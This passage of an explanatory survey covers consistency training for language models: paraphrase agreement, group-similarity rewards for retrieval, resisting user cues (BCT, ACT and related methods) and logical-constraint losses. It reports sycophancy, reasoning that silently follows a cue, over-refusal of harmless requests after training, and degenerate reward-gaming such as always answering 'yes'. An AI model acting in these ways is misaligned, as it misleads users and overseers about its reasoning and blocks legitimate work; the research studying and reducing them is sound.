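The table below shows the share of answer pairs that GPT-4 judged consistent across ten wordings of each of 56 test tasks. GPT-4's own answers scored 83.0%.

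| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned, one wording | Fine-tuned, ten wordings | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.6% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 57.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.5% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 81.0% |

The one-wording column separates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning from that of the two paraphrase stages. Llama-2-7B gained almost 20 points from ordinary fine-tuning and only 4 more from the paraphrase stages, so most of its improvement probably came from learning to do the tasks at all. For Vicuna-7B, the paraphrase stages contributed 12 of the 18 points it gained.

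Answer quality improved as well. The researchers themselves graded answers from the final Vicuna-13B model and from the version that had only the first stage of training. The answers differed in 27% of cases. Of those, the final model's answer was better in 31%, worse in 9% and equally good in the rest. But preference training needed a competent grader. When the original Vicuna-13B did the grading instead of the fine-tuned one, preference training lowered the model's word overlap with the reference answers from 0.413 after the first stage to 0.396, even though the grader could see the reference answer.

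### Rewarding agreement within a group

Many systems look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Rewording a question can then change which documents the system retrieves as well as how it answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems* separates the two effects. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a judge model rated 77.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's answer pairs consistent when each paraphrase retrieved its own documents, and 88.5% when every paraphrase came with the same documents. Wording alone therefore still caused some disagreement.

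The method that the researchers propose, Con-RAG, trains the answering model by reinforcement learning. For a question with n paraphrases, the model samples g answers to each. The reward for $o_{ij}$, the j-th answer to paraphrase i, is its average similarity to the answers sampled for all the other paraphrases:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)\,g}\sum_{u \ne i}\;\sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

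Training then uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same paraphrase and makes above-average answers more likely.

Suppose there are three wordings with two sampled answers each: Lima and Cusco for wording 1, Lima and Lima for wording 2, and Lima and Cusco for wording 3. Let sim be 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise. For wording 1, Lima matches three of the four answers to the other wordings and scores 0.75, while Cusco matches one and scores 0.25. The update therefore makes Lima more likely under wording 1, and likewise under wording 3. Both answers to wording 2 score 0.5, so the update changes nothing there. As with projection, the most common answer becomes more likely even when it is wrong.

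In the experiments, n was 6 and g was 4. Comparing every answer with all the answers to other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question, so the researchers compare each answer with only three others, which takes 72. For sim they use BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation that is quick to compute but crude. On single words, BLEU scores "Lima is the capital" against "Lima is not the capital" at 0.78. It scores "Lima" against "The capital is Lima" at only 0.05, because it penalises short answers. The reward therefore favours shared format as well as shared content.

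For questions with short answers, the researchers add a second reward for word overlap with the correct answer. With both rewards, Llama-3.1-8B's consistency rose by 11 to 24 points on four test sets. Its accuracy, measured as the share of answers that contained the reference answer, rose by 3 to 13 points. On TriviaQA, consistency rose from 77.8% to 91.3% and accuracy from 74% to 83%.

The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on TriviaQA with each reward alone.

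| Reward | Exactly matches reference | Contains reference | Answers consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Labels only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Agreement and labels | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* cites the rise in exact matches, from 42.0% to 51.5%, as evidence that agreement alone improves accuracy. But the share of answers that contained the reference rose by only one point. Most of the gain in exact matches probably came from shorter, more uniform answers, which a BLEU reward would encourage. Training on agreement alone also relied on some labels, because the paraphrasing model saw the correct answers to short-answer questions. The last row is more impressive, because agreement and labels together added 10 points, while each alone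 added 1 or 2.

Long answers give a cleaner test, because neither the reward nor the paraphrasing used labels. On ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, Llama-3.1-8B's consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and its accuracy, as scored by a judge model, rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3% and accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. The results have no error bars, and most of the accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests test sets of about a hundred questions. If so, the changes in accuracy are too small to mean much.

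Training raised Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy on ELI5 from 38% to 58%. But the untrained model reached 52% when it sampled its answers with a little randomness instead of always choosing the most likely word, so much of the gain may come from correcting a weakness in how the model generated text.

The researchers give two possible reasons why accuracy rose without labels. One is that training a model to answer paraphrases the same way works like data augmentation and teaches it to respond to meaning rather than wording. This is the weaker argument, because augmentation in image classification applies a known label to altered copies of an image, and here there is no label. The other is the assumption behind majority voting, that correct answers recur more often than invented ones. This assumption is more plausible with retrieval, since the model can base its answers on documents outside itself. The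 experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Training with the usual labels lowered accuracy on long answers. The researchers adapted Consistency Alignment and Chain of Guidance, a method that fine-tunes on answers selected for agreement across paraphrases, to the same retrieval system. On ELI5, the two methods reached 58.1% and 55.3% accuracy, compared with 74% for the untrained model. Matching one reference answer is a poor target when many different explanations would be right.

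To check for a degenerate solution, such as bland answers that suit any question, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on one long-answer dataset and tested it on the other. Compared with the untrained model, training on Natural Questions left accuracy on ELI5 at 74% and raised consistency from 62.8% to 69.5%. Training on ELI5 lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 61% to 57% and raised consistency from 53.2% to 56.8%. A model that had learned stock answers from one dataset should have lost much more accuracy on the other. However, both datasets contain open questions answered from Wikipedia, so this is a modest test of transfer.

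For long answers, the researchers also subtract a small KL penalty that keeps the model near its original state. They advise choosing the penalty's weight by accuracy on held-out questions rather than by the agreement reward, which keeps rising as the penalty shrinks. On TriviaQA the model did not collapse even without the penalty or an accuracy reward, whereas MedGemma collapsed with its KL loss. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already samples, and a single reply that fits every trivia question is rare, while a model that answers yes/no questions can always say "yes".

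### Hard paraphrases with the true answers

Yu and colleagues keep the labels and focus on the paraphrases. They first use reinforcement learning to train a paraphrase generator based on Qwen2.5-3B. The generator is rewarded for paraphrases that differ from one another and that a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, accepts as equivalent to the original. In a later stage, it gets a larger reward when a paraphrase makes a question-answering model wrongly answer a question that it had answered correctly in the original wording. A paraphrase that fails the equivalence test gets no reward.

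The generator's paraphrases cause errors even in strong models. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, a single paraphrase turned 9.9% of GPT-5's correct answers into wrong ones, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 26.0%. For Qwen2.5-3B the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. Some of these errors may come from paraphrases that the judge should have rejected. On questions from another dataset, the judge accepted 87.5% of paraphrases, while human annotators accepted 83.0% of a sample.

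Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the accepted paraphrases of SimpleQuestions training questions, each paired with the true answer. For testing, they wrote eight new paraphrases of each question and discarded any that changed the meaning. Paraphrase accuracy is the share of paraphrases that the model answers correctly, and any-accuracy is the share of questions for which it answers at least one paraphrase correctly.

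| Test set | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Paraphrase accuracy | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| SimpleQuestions | Robust accuracy | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| SimpleQuestions | Any-accuracy | 38.3% | 35.4% |
| PopQA | Paraphrase accuracy | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| PopQA | Robust accuracy | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| PopQA | Any-accuracy | 24.3% | 23.0% |

Robust accuracy also rose when other models wrote the test paraphrases, so Qwen3-8B had not just learned the generator's style. But any-accuracy fell in every comparison. Overall, the model became more reliable on facts it could already produce, without gaining new ones. On SimpleQuestions, among the questions it answered correctly in at least one wording, the share it answered correctly in every wording rose from 16% to 48%.

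Labels matter here because the model started out weak. Before training, it got every paraphrase wrong for 62% of the SimpleQuestions test questions. Rewarding agreement alone on those questions could only have strengthened a wrong answer. Training on the true answers at least pushes the model in the right direction wherever its answers to different wordings conflict.

The study lacks two controls, a model fine-tuned on the same answers with the original wordings and one fine-tuned on ordinary paraphrases. These could matter a lot, since Llama-2-7B gained almost 20 points from fine-tuning on a single wording. Some of the rise in robust accuracy may come from learning what kind of answer SimpleQuestions expects, and the smaller rise on PopQA is compatible with that.

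## The same answer whatever the user hints or believes

A user may attach an opinion to a question, as in "I think the capital of Peru is Cusco, but what do you think?" Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, define a cue as added text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. A cue can be an opinion, a suggested answer or flattery, such as "you're clever enough to see that it's Cusco". If x is the clean prompt and c(x) is the same prompt with a cue added, the consistency relation is f(c(x)) = f(x).

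Invariance to cues is harder to justify than invariance to paraphrases. Unlike a paraphrase, a cue adds information to the question by revealing what someone else believes, and a model may sometimes be right to use that information.

### When a hint carries information

Suppose Lima and Cusco are the only possible answers. A model gives Lima 60% on the clean prompt, and a user then suggests Lima. If users' suggestions are right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule raises Lima to 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 86%. If suggestions are right only half the time, Lima stays at 60%. So a model should ignore the user's suggestion completely only when it is no better than a guess.

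The relation fails more clearly when the user offers evidence. Suppose someone asks whether a regulator has approved a drug and pastes in the approval notice, which is newer than the model's training data. The model would answer "no" without the notice, but the right answer with it is "yes". Training the model to give the same answer to both prompts would teach it to ignore the notice. Developers therefore have to decide which added text counts as a cue, much as they have to decide which questions are paraphrases. The main training studies avoid the hard cases by adding suggestions without evidence, for an option that is either picked at random or known to be wrong.

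### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed the basic method, known as BCT:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with no cue, have it reason step by step, and keep the whole reply, y.
2. Add a cue that suggests one of the options, picked at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the reply y to the question with the cue.

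The loss is ordinary fine-tuning on a pseudo-label:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid c(x))\right]$$

Here θ₀ is the model before training, so the target stays fixed. The method resembles FixMatch, with the clean prompt in place of the lightly altered photo, but it has no confidence threshold or labelled loss.

One of their examples is a question about oil spills. On the clean prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned that spills reduce the nutrients available to plants and chose A. When the prompt favoured B, it reasoned that oil can break down and add nutrients. Neither reply mentioned the cue. Such reasoning can look sound enough to fool a human grader, but comparing the two replies exposes the conflict even if nobody knows the correct answer.

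Because the option is picked at random, the cue is sometimes right. Chua and colleagues wanted the model's reasoning to be uncorrelated with the cue, not anti-correlated. If every cue in training were wrong, a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, half of them without step-by-step reasoning. The only cues in these pairs were suggested answers. Another 10,000 examples paired ordinary instructions with the model's own replies, which kept it close to its original behaviour. A control model was trained on the same kind of data without the cues. The table shows how much more often each model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured that answer. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

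| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

All the test questions came from datasets not used in training. BCT had little effect when the cue was an argument for a wrong answer, which is the cue closest to evidence. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas other cues only draw its attention to one option. BCT did not reduce the effect of the order of options, where the prompt contains no extra text to ignore. Training with 64 wordings of the suggestion reduced the average effect of untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% for a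 single wording.

The training had small drawbacks. Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. The score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following, rose from 8.35 to 8.41 after training, but was 8.25 when the researchers left out the ordinary instructions. On tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model had learned to ignore some text that it should have followed.

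BCT didn't make the model more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues measured how much answers varied over ten rewordings of a question, using entropy, which is zero when all the answers match. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, for both BCT and the control.

### Matching activations instead of answers

While BCT compares the model's outputs, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares its internal states. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a list of numbers, called activations, that the model keeps for each token. The running total is called the residual stream.

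The researchers first tested the idea without any training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a clean prompt, recorded its activations, and pasted them in while the model processed the same prompt with a cue added. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the pasted activations. Pasting in the activations of only one layer raised the figure from 49% to 65%.

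Activation consistency training, or ACT, trains the model to produce those activations itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(c(x)) - \text{sg}\bigl(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\bigr) \right\|^2\right]$$

The term h is the residual stream at token t and layer l, and sg is the stop-gradient, which holds the clean activations fixed.

The average covers only the tokens after the cue, where the two prompts match. If a user says they favour option A and then asks for 2 + 2, with 5 as option A and 4 as option B, the loss compares activations only from the start of the sum onwards. Training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge. Using only the tokens after the cue weakens ACT when the cue comes at the end of the prompt, because few matching tokens follow it.

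Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user. The first percentage in each cell below is how often the model avoided a wrong suggestion on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The second is its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions. "Older targets" means ordinary fine-tuning on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

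| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | Older targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

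The two consistency methods did about equally well on the Gemma models, with gains of 10 to 15 points and little change in accuracy. Gemini already resisted most suggestions, and BCT added 3 points. ACT added less than 1 point, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Both methods also made models more likely to refuse disguised harmful requests. BCT had the larger effect, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

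The researchers had expected ACT either to fail or to clearly beat BCT, because it constrains the model's computation more directly. Since it did neither, they consider BCT the easier choice for a developer. The two methods still seem to work differently inside the model. During BCT training on Gemma 3 4B, the gap between clean and cued activations grew, and ACT training barely reduced the BCT loss.

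### Where in the network to impose agreement

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, in which every token gathers information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added a consistency loss for each type of block. AttCT compares attention weights, the shares of attention that a token gives to each earlier token. MLPCT compares the activations inside the MLP block, using the angle between them.

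Attention weights sum to one, so AttCT can treat them as probability distributions. For clean weights P and cued weights Q, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from their average, M:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Unlike the KL divergence, this is symmetric and stays finite even when one distribution gives zero attention weight to a token and the other does not.

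The study trained five models with each of four methods, using 4,000 prompts with suggested answers. Training changed only small matrices added to the attention blocks and left the original weights frozen. The table gives the effect of the cue on held-out prompts, again measured as the rise in the share of wrong answers that match it.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
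| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6% | 41.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7% | 17.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.9% | 33.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% |

MMLU accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of its starting value in every run. The comparison, in which the internal targets look far better than BCT, is probably unfair to BCT. Irpan and colleagues, who searched for a good learning rate for each method, got about the same improvement from BCT and ACT on Gemma 3 4B, the model on which BCT hardly worked here. Gupta and colleagues also tuned the learning rates and trained the methods on identical data. In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, BCT removed at least three quarters of the trained cue's effect, while ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama 3.1 8B, BCT removed the least. The ranking seems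 to depend at least as much on the model and the training recipe as on where the loss applies.

Learning to resist a suggested answer also carries over only weakly to other kinds of sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues tested their models on 999 sycophancy questions from the AI company Anthropic, on which a model with no sycophancy would score 50%. The average sycophancy rate was 90% before training and still 78% to 84% afterwards. The best single result, 46%, came from BCT on Gemma 3 27B.

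The choice of target matters more when the problem is in the model's reply than when it is in how the model reads the prompt. In one experiment, a simulated user rejected every answer for 20 turns until Gemma 3 27B's replies sounded distressed. BCT almost eliminated the distress, while the three internal methods made it worse.

Gautam and colleagues found that ACT, AttCT and MLPCT shift the model's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifts them in a different direction. Copying a single activation from an ACT-trained model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where training had corrected the answer. Combining methods didn't help, whether by alternating them or by applying one after the other.

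Gupta and colleagues looked instead at a few attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) that carry the cue's influence to the answer. After training, resetting those heads to the values they have when the prompt contains no cue still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the cue's influence, but the same heads still carried it.

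### The clean answer as the target

BCT, ACT and the two newer methods all assume that the clean answer is the better one. Irpan and colleagues consider this the main limitation, since the same training could make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they kept only prompts that the model had handled safely without the disguise. Africa and Mani find that BCT and ACT can make already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

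One advantage of BCT is that the model writes its own targets just before training, so they match its current abilities and guidelines. Irpan and colleagues argue that a fixed set of answers goes stale when the developer's guidelines change or when newer models become more capable than the one that wrote them. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. The evidence for fresh targets was weaker when the old targets came from a model only one generation back. MMLU accuracy was then 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh targets, and the old targets sometimes did better on other measures.

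Fresh targets can still be wrong, in which case a correct hint is a better guide than the clean answer. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, 239 of the 1,213 cues named the right option. Gemma 2 2B's clean answer disagreed with 144 of those cues, so BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion and give a wrong answer.

They then tested whether trained models could distinguish correct hints from wrong ones. They took questions a model had got wrong on its own and added, before the options, a cue naming either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. After training with BCT, ACT, AttCT or a related reinforcement-learning method, they followed both far less, and correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Training had put every cue at the start of the prompt. When the cue came at the end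 instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Training with cues in four positions made BCT work on cues at the end as well, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

Gupta and colleagues tried two variants of BCT with better targets, but neither solved the problem. In one, they shifted the clean answer distribution towards the cued option, as Bayes' rule would if the cue were right 80% of the time. In the other, they used the correct labels to fix the target whenever the cue was right. Both variants preserved more of the effect of correct cues, but also more of the effect of wrong ones. The experiments cover only two small models that answer with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering might learn to tell correct cues from wrong ones.

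Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and others (2026), who make the cue correct half the time and use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The trained models resist wrong cues and keep their performance when the cue is right. But this reward needs a label for every question, a requirement that BCT and ACT were meant to avoid.

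## Negation and implication as training constraints

A reworded question should get the same answer. Logical relations ask for more, because the answers have to fit together without being identical. Negation consistency requires the probabilities that a model gives to a statement A and to its denial to sum to one:

$$p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1$$

Contrast-consistent search, which looks for true statements in a model's activations, builds on the same condition. Implication consistency requires a model that accepts both A and "A implies B" to accept B. In probabilities, this means p(B) ≥ p(A), because B is true whenever A is.

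A model can satisfy the negation constraint and still violate the implication constraint. Suppose it gives 90% to "an albatross is a bird" and 10% to the denial, then 20% to "an albatross is an animal" and 80% to the denial. Both pairs sum to one, as negation requires. But every bird is an animal, so the model should give "an albatross is an animal" at least 90%. Conversely, a model that answers "yes" to everything never breaks an implication but always breaks negation. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B, a large open model from Meta, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

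### From a rule to a loss

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li and colleagues, 2019) turned logical rules into losses for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. One rule was that if sentence P contradicts sentence H, then H contradicts P. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) used logical rules in question answering to create extra training questions and penalise conflicting answers. Hosseini and colleagues (2021) trained BERT not to complete a negated sentence with the word that fits the original.

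Calanzone and colleagues use one loss for any rule made of "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

1. Ask the model a yes/no question about each fact in the rule, and read off the probability of "yes".
2. List every combination of true and false that satisfies the rule.
3. Compute the probability of each combination by multiplying the probabilities of its separate answers.
4. Add these up to get the probability that the rule holds. The loss is its negative logarithm.

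In symbols, with α for the rule, z for a combination that satisfies it, and p_j for the probability that the model gives to fact j,

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log \sum_{z \text{ satisfies } \alpha}\;\; \prod_{j:\, z_j = \text{true}} p_j \prod_{j:\, z_j = \text{false}} (1 - p_j)$$

This is the semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is also the projection penalty from the first section, applied to yes/no answers. Rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form can change a loss like Li and colleagues', but not the semantic loss, which depends only on which combinations of answers satisfy the rule.

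A rule about K facts has 2^K combinations of true and false, so listing them becomes impractical as K grows. Calanzone and colleagues instead compile each rule into a circuit, a graph of sums and products that avoids repeated calculations. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds on their main dataset.

For the rule "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal", the probabilities above give four combinations:

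| Bird | Animal | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Holds |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Broken |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Holds |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Holds |

The rule holds with probability 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.28, so the loss is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27.

### Denying the premise

The implication "A implies B" is violated only when A is true and B is false. If a model assigns them probabilities a and b, and the two are treated as independent, this combination has probability a(1 − b), so the loss is −ln(1 − a + ab). The loss falls when b rises, but also when a falls. For example, a model might give 90% to "an albatross is a bird" and 20% to "an albatross is an animal". Raising "animal" to 95% gives a loss of 0.046, while cutting "bird" to 5% gives 0.041. The loss is therefore slightly lower when the model denies that an albatross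 is a bird than when it accepts that an albatross is an animal.

The update makes a smaller change to whichever belief the model holds more firmly. Gradient descent on the two scores behind these probabilities lowers A's score in proportion to 1 − a and raises B's in proportion to b. If "bird" starts at 90% and "animal" at 20%, one step of size 1 moves them to 87% and 29%, which is the right correction. If they start at 70% and 10%, the same step lowers "bird" to 58% but raises "animal" only to 12%. The loss does not depend on which belief is true.

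In classical logic, a rule with a false premise is automatically true. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) lists this "vacuous truth" among inferences that are formally valid but that people find unacceptable. Few people would say that a model respects the rule that birds are animals if it satisfies the rule by denying that there are any birds.

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this escape "implication bias" and show it in small classifiers. In one example, they trained a network to classify points by shape and colour, using labels for shape only and a rule that everything blue is a circle. The network got the colours right at first, but after training with the rule it no longer classified anything as blue. Most points were neither blue nor circles, and each of these pushed the network slightly further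 towards predicting "not blue".

Their remedy is to ignore or shrink the rule's loss on examples where it is already small, since most of those have nothing to do with the rule. They tested it on addition puzzles in which photos stand for digits. With one labelled photo per class, accuracy was 19% with a standard logic loss, 68% with the semantic loss and 86% with the remedy. On a harder task, where the rules only linked classes to broader categories, every method scored within about a point of training without rules. The remedy can't help when the premise is relevant but weakly held. With the premise A at 70% and the conclusion at 10%, the loss is 0.99, so the example would count in full and the update would still mostly lower A.

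Calanzone and colleagues label the premise, which stops the model from satisfying the rule by lowering its probability for a true premise. If the training data labels "an albatross is a bird" as true, "yes, yes" is the only acceptable combination. The loss becomes −ln(0.9 × 0.2), or 1.71, and lowering the probability of "bird" now raises it. If the data labels the premise false, the loss lowers the premise's probability and doesn't affect the conclusion's. The label therefore determines which belief training changes. It also makes the method much closer to ordinary training with labels than its name suggests, because a premise labelled true and a trusted rule together imply a label for the conclusion.

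### What the training achieved

Calanzone and colleagues trained mainly on BeliefBank, a set of simple facts and rules. Its training set has 1,072 labelled facts about seven things, such as an albatross and a computer, and its test set has 12,636 facts about 85 others. They measured factual accuracy with F1, which combines the share of "true" answers that are right with the share of true facts that the model labels true. For implication, they measured how often the model accepts a rule's conclusion when it accepts the premise. This measure leaves out rules whose premise the model denies.

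The experiments used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, and withheld from training the facts that appear only as conclusions of rules. Training with the semantic loss raised F1 on the 85 new entities from 0.81 to 0.96 and implication consistency from 0.83 to 0.99. ConCoRD, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers with an external solver, reached 0.91 on both measures. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled facts lowered F1 to 0.03, because about 90% of the facts are false and the model learned to answer "false".

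That baseline is weak. A fairer one would use a program to apply the rules to the labelled premises, then fine-tune on the resulting conclusions, but none of the baselines does this. When ordinary fine-tuning had access to 75% of the training facts, including conclusions, it reached an F1 of 0.97 and scored 0.98 on implication, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for the semantic loss. So the rules help most when labels for the conclusions are scarce.

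The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with different constraints. The table shows results on the 85 new things, averaged over four ways of phrasing the answer, such as "yes"/"no" and "true"/"false". Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and training | F1 on facts | Implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
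| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| Implication only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Both constraints | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 44.9 |

The model trained only on implication got almost every fact right, yet it gave a statement and its denial the same answer 99% of the time, probably because it had learned to ignore the word "not". Training on implication alone therefore destroyed the model's consistency under negation. Training on both relations made the model somewhat less accurate on facts but gave the best balance of accuracy and consistency, well ahead of a model ten times the size.

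The model trained only on negation was also sensitive to the answer format. Its negation score was 1.00 when it answered "yes" or "no" and 0.92 with "true" or "false", but at most 0.01 with "correct"/"incorrect" or "right"/"wrong". The model trained on both constraints scored between 0.76 and 0.91 in all four formats. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their training does not harm fluency, although perplexity rose by about a fifth in the models trained on negation or on both constraints.

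They also tested whether a model applies a class's properties to its members. After training on six broad categories from the ConceptNet knowledge base, such as "dog" and "boat", the 7B model's F1 on 432 narrower categories rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and its negation consistency rose from 0.26 to 0.42. But its consistency on contrapositives ("if it isn't an animal, it isn't a bird") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

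The last test used science proofs from EntailmentBank, without further training. Every statement in this set is true, so a model can score perfectly by always answering "yes", and a high score doesn't show that it can follow longer chains of reasoning. The implication-only model scored at least 0.96 at every depth of proof, but in the yes/no format it answered "yes" to 2,557 of 2,635 statements and "no" to none. The negation-only model also never answered "no", and it scored 0.99 despite its poor grasp of the facts. The model trained on both constraints answered "no" to some statements and scored about 0.63.

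### Rewarding logical relations

Reinforcement learning can impose the same relations on models that reason at length before they reply. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) apply it to negation without labels. They ask a model that reads images whether object A is left of object B, then ask again after mirroring the image or swapping the objects in the question, either of which reverses the correct answer. The reward is 1 if the two answers are consistent and 0 otherwise.

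Lucky guesses are the main problem, because two random yes/no answers are consistent half the time. The researchers sample eight answers to each version and pair them to give the lowest total reward. With four answers, for example, suppose the model answers True, True, True, False to the original and False, False, False, True to the mirrored version. Pairing them in order gives four consistent pairs, but the least favourable pairing gives only two. With eight samples, a model that guesses earns about 0.2 per pair instead of 0.5, and only a model with unanimous answers to each version earns the full reward.

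This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on four spatial tasks from 63.4% to 76.8%, compared with 79.6% for training on the correct answers. The small gap is impressive, but a model that always reversed left and right would also earn the full reward, as the Cusco answers got a perfect score.

When labels are available, adding a reward for consistency seems to contribute less. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for correct answers plus a bonus for agreement between different presentations of a problem. The bonus counts only agreement above chance, so a model that always says "yes" gets none. The effect of the bonus was no larger than the 1.3 to 2.8 point variation between random seeds. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) describes models that extract facts from documents, where a fifth of the reward is for obeying logical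 rules. On one dataset, extraction improved while consistency fell from 0.909 to 0.900, so the improvement probably came from the labelled part of the reward. The consistency term also has no effect on outputs that trigger no rule, so a model can avoid it by leaving out a rule's premise.

A developer can also decide in advance which answer training should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) is a method for making a model's behaviour consistent with its stated principles. The usual update changes both, but a one-sided version changes only the behaviour or only the principles.

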